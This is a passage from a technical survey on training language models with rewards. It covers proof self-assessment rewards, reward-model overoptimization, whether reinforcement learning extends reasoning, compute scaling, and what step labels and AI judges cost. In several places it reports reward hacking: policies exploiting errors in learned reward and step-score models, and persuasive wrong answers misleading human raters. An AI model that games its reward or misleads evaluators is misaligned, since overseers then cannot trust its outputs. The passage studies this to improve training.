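R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is the accuracy of the predicted grade multiplied by the quality of the analysis. A fundamentally flawed proof earns nothing if the generator presents it as perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator correctly identifies the faults. A proof with minor gaps earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment. Only a complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes.

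As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to label by hand. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. A proof with enough confirmed faults got the lowest score assigned, and a proof with none got 1. Most of the remaining cases were ambiguous and could be discarded or sent to experts. In the last two training iterations, automatic labels replaced human labels entirely.

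If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a subtle error, 64 analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. But a proof still gets a label of 1 if the verifier never recognises its error.

The outside information enters at the beginning, through the grading rules and the experts' scores for proofs and analyses. Later iterations use computation to apply that standard to new proofs. The paper reports that automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but it doesn't test how many iterations could continue without new expert labels.

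With extensive search and repeated checking, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these final proofs, so the results do not depend on the verifier's scores. Feedback during training was still sparse because the generator received a single reward for each response, even though the verifier examined the whole argument.

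### Learned preferences can be optimised too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly against an imperfect reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, which would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences and then trained the policy against those smaller models, so they could compare the reward the policy was maximising with the gold score it was supposed to improve.

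The trained reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and often fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gold score followed one formula for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

R_best-of-N(d) = d(α − βd) and R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that benefit. Both values depend on the method. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls back to zero when d reaches 5.

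Larger reward models and more preference data allowed more improvement before the decline. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score reachable at a given distance from the starting policy, so its effect was similar to stopping training early.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combined several reward models so that the policy could not exploit one model's mistakes as easily. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the models can share errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar overoptimization curves in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. DeepSeek's decision to use preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of training is consistent with these findings.

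### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

An answer key is much harder to exploit, but training on one may have another limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that it lost some rare ones in the process.

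Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in self-improvement, but here the reward came from known correct answers, so an outside signal evidently does not prevent a policy from narrowing. In Yue and colleagues' tests, distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems the student could solve, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student had not produced itself.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning on hard problems and found valid solutions for most of them, so luck does not explain the whole result. But pass@k can still overstate the ability of a base model whose guesses are more varied.

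The comparison also has to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In a LessWrong discussion, *Tsinghua paper: Does RL Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, one commenter noted that a fair test for DeepSeek would compare DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero. The full R1 model was also trained on supervised examples, so its abilities cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks the range of problems the trained model could solve stayed the same or shrank.

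Some plateaus in long training runs come from the training settings. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes runs in which progress stopped and the KL divergence jumped, and one in which scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. Training could continue after the researchers replaced the reference policy with a more recent one and cleared the optimiser's stored state. With a newer reference, the KL penalty leaves the policy room to move further.

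Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test different problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) divides problems into four groups based on the original model's performance, from easily solved to out of reach. The losses occur mainly on boundary problems, which the original model solves only occasionally. Performance can barely fall on out-of-reach problems because the original model solves almost none of them. A test made up mostly of boundary problems can therefore show a loss where a set of unfamiliar puzzles shows a gain.

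The model's starting ability also limits the gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) argues that a model can't learn from rewards on problems where it has no correct rollout unless it gets some external structure, such as a sequence of easier problems. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a model that already knew individual text operations learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. It could then handle longer combinations than those in its training.

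Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so it could solve anything with unlimited attempts. In practice, "beyond the base model" means beyond what the base model can do in a chosen number of attempts. If a model's success rate rises from one in a billion attempts to one in two, that is a new ability for any user.

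### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how accuracy grows during training with verifiable rewards. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the average success rate per attempt after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose three training recipes all start at 20% with B equal to 1:

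| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, C_mid 10,000 | Ceiling 60%, C_mid 5,000 | Ceiling 70%, C_mid 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| 30,000 | 50.0% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 58.1% | 61.7% |

The second recipe is faster than the first but levels off at the same performance. The third performs worst after 10,000 hours but best by 100,000, so a short experiment can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

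Khatri and colleagues found that several training choices mainly affect how fast performance improves, including the order of the problems, how the algorithm normalises advantages, and how it averages the loss over tokens and solutions. Other choices raise the level at which performance plateaus, such as a larger model, larger batches, more room for long solutions and some changes to the loss function.

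Numerical precision also affected the plateau. The software that generates solutions and the software that trains on them can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratios used in each update. Calculating the final layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Without that test, researchers could easily have mistaken the lower plateau for a limit of the base model.

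The curve can help predict how a run will continue. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. But A is an estimate for one recipe on one kind of problem, and it measures the success rate of single attempts. A can rise while the model loses rare solutions, so it does not settle the dispute about pass@k.

### What stops the improvement

The same flat curve can have several causes, and denser feedback helps with only some of them.

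If the policy is exploiting its reward, making the feedback more accurate matters more than adding more of it. Step scores from a learned PRM give the policy more chances to find scoring errors it can exploit, and it often finds them. Reliable step checks, such as a calculator that rejects false arithmetic or a chess engine that tests each claim, remove ways to earn the reward without sound reasoning.

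Lost diversity has a different signature, because the reward can be perfectly accurate while the policy stops trying alternatives. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes this as entropy collapse, in which a model becomes overconfident early and explores less. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relationship as

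R = −a e^H + b,

where R is performance, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are positive constants. When the entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than b − a. Step rewards may delay this by preserving good steps from failed solutions, as Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards seemed to do. But a dense reward that always favours one style of solution would make the narrowing worse.

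Training can also run out of informative problems. When every solution to a problem is right, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Checking the reasoning can still separate sound solutions from lucky ones, but if all of them are sound, the policy needs harder problems. The case for denser feedback is much stronger when every solution is wrong. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) identifies this situation as a basic limitation of verifiable rewards, along with their inability to credit individual steps. A step-level judge can address both limitations.

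The hardest case is a plateau caused by the base model's limits. However many scores there are, they can only rank what the policy writes. If the policy never writes the correct expansion in the fraction problem, marking step 5 as wrong will discourage that error but won't supply the missing 14. A written correction or a worked solution could supply it, because such feedback includes a better step as well as an assessment of the old one. A larger model or easier problems that teach the missing skill might also help.

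## What does each kind of feedback cost?

Much of the difference in cost between answer keys and step labels arises because an answer key works for every solution to a problem, while a step label applies to only one solution. Once somebody has written down that the numerator is 14, a program can grade every solution to the fraction problem that the policy writes. If a person marks step 5 of one solution as wrong, it takes a trained PRM to extend that judgement to others.

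| Dataset | Human work | Amount of work | Feedback values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Marking each step up to the first error | 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems | 800,000 step labels |
| Uesato and colleagues' PRM data | Marking the first major mistake | 1,560 solutions to 530 problems | 9,856 step labels |
| Uesato and colleagues' ORM data | Writing GSM8K's answer key | 7,118 answers | About 680,000 whole-solution labels |
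| InstructGPT's reward-model data | Ranking four to nine answers | 33,000 prompts | 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons |

The last column does not measure human effort well. Uesato and colleagues' annotators made one decision per solution, and each decision produced about six step labels. InstructGPT's range comes from multiplying 33,000 prompts by the 6 to 36 pairs in each ranking, but the pairs overlap heavily. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons but conveys at most log₂ 9!, or 18.5 bits. When the researchers shuffled the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

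Worked solutions, which a model can imitate, take much more writing than final answers. Uesato and colleagues count hundreds of tokens of supervision per question for worked solutions and one to four for final answers.

### Work that never reaches the model

Researchers pay for more labels than they use. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions and discarded about a quarter of them, including labels from quality checks and solutions that a labeller could not finish. They also had to abandon their first labelling procedure, in which labellers judged several alternatives for each step and wrote their own when all were bad. The alternatives were often repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long solutions that made little progress. That procedure produced only about 5% of the final data.

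Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators and accepted the 21 who found the first major mistake in at least three of four trial solutions. They gave a fifth of the problems to two annotators each, then discarded all the work of four annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time, which was 21% of the data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the same problems to decide whom to remove.

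Measuring the quality of reasoning also requires step labels, even for a policy trained only on final answers. To estimate trace error for ten systems, Uesato and colleagues had people check 2,000 solutions, more than the 1,560 used to train the PRM.

### How long labelling takes

There is no reliable price for a step label in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues report neither pay nor labelling times, and Uesato and colleagues say only that participants earned at least the local living wage. Two later projects on proofs report hours.

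For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. The grading took over 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that judging about 20,900 competition proofs only as right or wrong would take at least 1,200 hours, or about 3.4 minutes per proof.

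The 44-fold difference doesn't measure how much step labels add to the cost. The *Hard2Verify* figure includes three rounds of review, and its annotators graded every step, even those after the first error. They were grading solutions from three of the strongest models of 2025, whose mistakes can be subtle. The *ProofVerifier* figure is a minimum for work that nobody completed, and some of its proofs are deliberately bad, such as refusals, which take seconds to reject.

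At these two rates, people would have needed either 5,800 or 254,000 hours to read all 101,599 solutions collected for PRM800K. The lower figure is probably more accurate because most of PRM800K's problems are easier than olympiad proofs, but the range is too wide to base a budget on.

### Why the first error costs little extra

Without an answer key, a labeller has to look for the first mistake even to judge a whole solution, which is partly why Lightman and colleagues had labelling stop at that mistake. On the faulty fraction solution, recording "step 5" instead of "wrong" takes one more click. On a correct solution, both kinds of labeller read all six lines. The step label can therefore carry up to 2.8 bits instead of 1 for nearly the same reading time.

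This argument holds only if there is no quicker way to reject a solution than checking its working. In the fraction problem, a labeller who needs only a verdict can skip the working and substitute 7 into the original fraction, which takes one line. A labeller who has to locate the mistake must still find step 5. Many equations and puzzles can be checked in a similar way. A reader may also notice an absurd conclusion first and then have to work backwards to the mistake that caused it.

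In proofs, "first error" needs a more careful definition. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, has annotators record all relevant issues up to the first fatal error and not stop at a minor local defect. To know whether a gap is fatal, an annotator may have to read on and see how much of the proof depends on it.

Grading the steps after the first error costs still more. In *Hard2Verify*, any step derived from an earlier mistake counts as incorrect, so annotators had to trace which later claims relied on that mistake. Lightman and colleagues avoided this work by stopping at the first error, so their labels give no information about the rest of the solution.

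### Choosing which solutions to label

Active learning means choosing the examples a model is likely to learn most from. Lightman and colleagues did this for PRM800K by selecting convincing wrong answers, and they retrained the PRM on the latest labels before each new round.

In a separate, smaller experiment, "Let's Verify Step by Step" measured the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. A small process reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. The researchers then selected up to 200 per problem for labelling. Of these, 80% were the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers, and the rest were the highest-scoring of those that remained, right or wrong. The researchers estimated from the slopes of the fitted learning curves that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random.

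At that rate, 75,000 selected solutions would be as useful as 195,000 random ones, saving 120,000 human readings. Generating 1,000 solutions to each of 12,000 problems would produce 12 million solutions, or 100 for every reading saved. This is worthwhile if a model can write a solution for a fraction of a cent and a person needs several minutes to read one.

The saving in hours is probably smaller than 2.6-fold, because the method selects for subtle mistakes, which take people longer to label than obvious ones. The experiment didn't measure this extra time because the large PRM supplied the labels, and it labels both kinds equally quickly. The largest selected dataset also performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because taking 200 solutions out of 1,000 left less variety to choose from. Retraining the small PRM between rounds of selection made the process unstable and brought no improvement.

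The method also needs an answer key to identify convincing solutions that are wrong, because a high score alone might only mean that the solution is correct.

### Replacing people with completions

Monte Carlo labels require computation instead of reading time. Nobody labelled all of PRM800K this way, so the figures for it here are calculated from its size. Eight completions for each of its 800,000 steps would be 6.4 million completions. Binary search would need about four checks for an eleven-step solution, which is close to PRM800K's average length. With eight completions per check, 75,000 solutions would take 2.4 million completions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training run used about 5.3 million rollouts, though many were far longer.

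As solutions get longer, the amount of generated text grows faster than the number of completions, because there are more steps to start from and each completion is longer. In a ten-step solution, eight completions from each of the first nine steps come to about 360 new steps. In a hundred-step solution, eight from each of the first 99 come to about 39,600, or 110 times as many. Binary search needs four checks for the short solution and seven for the long one. If each check uses eight completions that cover half the solution on average, the generated text grows from 160 steps to 2,800, or about 18-fold.

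The number of steps a human labeller reads can grow more slowly than the length of the solution, because long solutions often go wrong well before the end and the labeller can stop at the first error. If each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the labeller reads an average of about 8 steps of a 10-step solution, but only about 20 of a 100-step one. However, each step may take longer to check in a long solution, because it can depend on many earlier ones.

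Training the PRM takes far fewer hours than labelling its data. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one on PRM800K's human labels in about 4.25 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Their unsupervised version took about 5.5 hours, or 44 GPU-hours, but the extra ten GPU-hours are negligible compared with the thousands of hours that labelling takes.

### Running a judge during training

A reward model has to score every rollout, so it uses compute throughout training. The amount depends on whether the model only reads the solution or also generates text.

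Kim and colleagues timed chess training on four H100 GPUs. A training step took about 610 seconds with outcome reward alone and 630 seconds with verifiable process supervision, a 3% increase that adds less than two hours over the 300-step run. These times exclude the chess-engine analysis of every training position, which the researchers had done beforehand. They had also built 10,000 example analyses for the initial format training.

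Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge added 25% to the run time, which would be roughly 13 hours on a run of about 51 hours. Each step produced 1,024 solutions, so the judge had about 307,000 to score over the run. Because GPT-4o-mini was a commercial model, the extra hours don't show how much computing it used or what it cost.

For other reward models, a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate. Running a network over a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes about six. If the policy has 7 billion parameters, generating a token and then training on it takes 56 billion operations. The additions below assume that every other model is the same size:

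| Addition to ordinary training | Extra operations per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| PRM or ORM that stays fixed | 14 billion | 25% |
| Implicit PRM that stays fixed, with its reference model | 28 billion | 50% |
| Implicit PRM retrained on every batch, with its reference model | At least 56 billion | At least 100% |

The increase in training time should be smaller, because a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once, while the policy has to generate them one at a time. An implicit PRM also adds less computation if the training objective already includes a KL penalty against the same reference model, because that model then has to process each solution anyway. A judge that writes out its reasoning loses this speed advantage because it also generates text one token at a time. Retraining may still be worth the extra computation.

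### Votes, self-play and rereading

A majority vote can require no extra sampling, because GRPO already samples a group of solutions to each problem and the vote can use the same group. Rewards for confidence use token probabilities that the model has already calculated. More text must be generated if the vote needs a larger sample than training does. A method that samples 64 solutions for the vote and trains on eight of them generates eight times as much text as ordinary GRPO with groups of eight.

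Self-play needs extra computation to find suitable problems, because the solver has to attempt each one repeatedly to show how difficult it is. Suppose the setter writes 1,000 problems, the solver attempts each ten times, and half the problems turn out to have the right difficulty. Finding those 500 problems takes 10,000 rollouts. Training on them with eight new rollouts for each takes another 4,000, so most of the rollouts go into finding the problems. Reusing the first set of attempts for training would reduce the total.

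Denser feedback can also save computation. Zhao and colleagues limited self-distillation to less than 1% of the generated text per problem that they allowed for GRPO. But a stronger model had already written the worked solutions, so some of the computation took place outside the training run.

### The costs side by side

The next table leaves out the rollouts that every method needs to train the policy. "Proportional" means that doubling the length of a solution roughly doubles the extra cost.

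| Approach | Human labels | Extra compute | What must already exist | Growth with solution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (RLHF) | One ranking or choice per set of answers | Training and running a reward model | People who can compare the answers | Proportional, for every answer read |
| Answer check | One answer or set of tests per problem | Very little | Answer key or tests | Almost none for a short answer |
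| ORM | None beyond the answer key | Training and running a second model | Answer key | Proportional |
| PRM with human labels | One reading per solution, up to the first error | Training and running a second model | People who can follow the reasoning | At most proportional if each step takes equally long |
| PRM with Monte Carlo labels | None beyond the answer key | Eight or so completions per check, then as above | Answer key and a competent completer | Roughly with the square of length; less with binary search |
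| Implicit PRM | None beyond the answer key | A second model and a reference model, often with retraining | Answer key | Proportional |
| Program that checks steps | None, or worked examples of the format | Little if reference results exist in advance | Exact rules, an engine or a calculator | Proportional |
| Language-model judge | None, or a sample for auditing | One or more written checks per solution | A capable judge | At least proportional |
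| Self-distillation | None, or a worked solution per problem | A second reading of each rollout | A solution or other useful feedback | Proportional |
| Majority vote or confidence | None for training | None, or a larger sample | A policy that is already right often enough | Proportional for any extra samples |
| Self-play with a vote | None for training | Writing problems and testing their difficulty | A policy that can write usable problems | Proportional for each test attempt |

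The last two approaches still need some known answers if researchers want to stop before accuracy falls.

### When there is no answer key

For problems with short, known answers, an answer check costs almost nothing per solution, so it is a much cheaper way to produce feedback in bulk than human step labels. Step labels are worth their price only if they catch wrong working or teach a PRM something that the check misses.

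There is no cheap way to grade a proof, because a person has to read the argument even to judge whether it is correct. Marking the first error as well may cost little more. Guo estimates that step labels have a 6.7-fold advantage on 20-step solutions, so if they cost a fifth more, they would still be more than five times better value for money. The estimate is uncertain, but step labels would be better value even if the advantage were much smaller.

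Monte Carlo labels also stop working when there is no final answer to check the completer's solutions against. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but a person or another program must first translate the ordinary argument into that language correctly.

Pandit and colleagues point out that experts can't audit every solution in a training run. Even at 3.4 minutes each, grading 5.3 million rollouts would take about 300,000 hours. Human labels therefore have to be used to train or test an automatic judge, which then grades the rollouts.

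*ProofVerifier* reduced the human work to under 100 hours by having language models label the proofs. Three models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. They then grouped the proofs by problem source, prompting method and the model that wrote them, and had people check a small sample from each group. They accepted 18 of the 30 groups they audited, and in those 18, human judgements matched the models' labels 94.3% of the time on average. At five judgements each, the 20,904 proofs in the training set would account for over 100,000 model judgements, and the discarded proofs would add more. Requiring unanimity probably also removes many of the difficult cases from which a verifier could learn most.

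Judges that work well on ordinary mathematics can fail on hard proofs. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 at finding errors on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7, so a usable judge for hard proofs may have to be an expensive model. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that, on unfamiliar research mathematics, language models could easily mistake false proofs for correct ones if the language sounded formal. Its test set had only 21 proofs, because each one needed a definite verdict from experts.

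Judging each step can require more expertise than judging the outcome. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts, where a designer can measure power consumption and area without understanding how a model arrived at the layout, but would need detailed knowledge of chip design to judge each decision. In medicine or scientific research, however, the outcome may take months to appear, and an expert's opinion of each step may be the only feedback that arrives in time to use.

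An essay or a general request may have no correct outcome and no sequence of steps that every good answer follows. A preference between two answers is then often the cheapest usable signal. But it is cheap only if people judge quickly, and Wen and colleagues showed how easily a persuasive wrong answer can mislead people who do.
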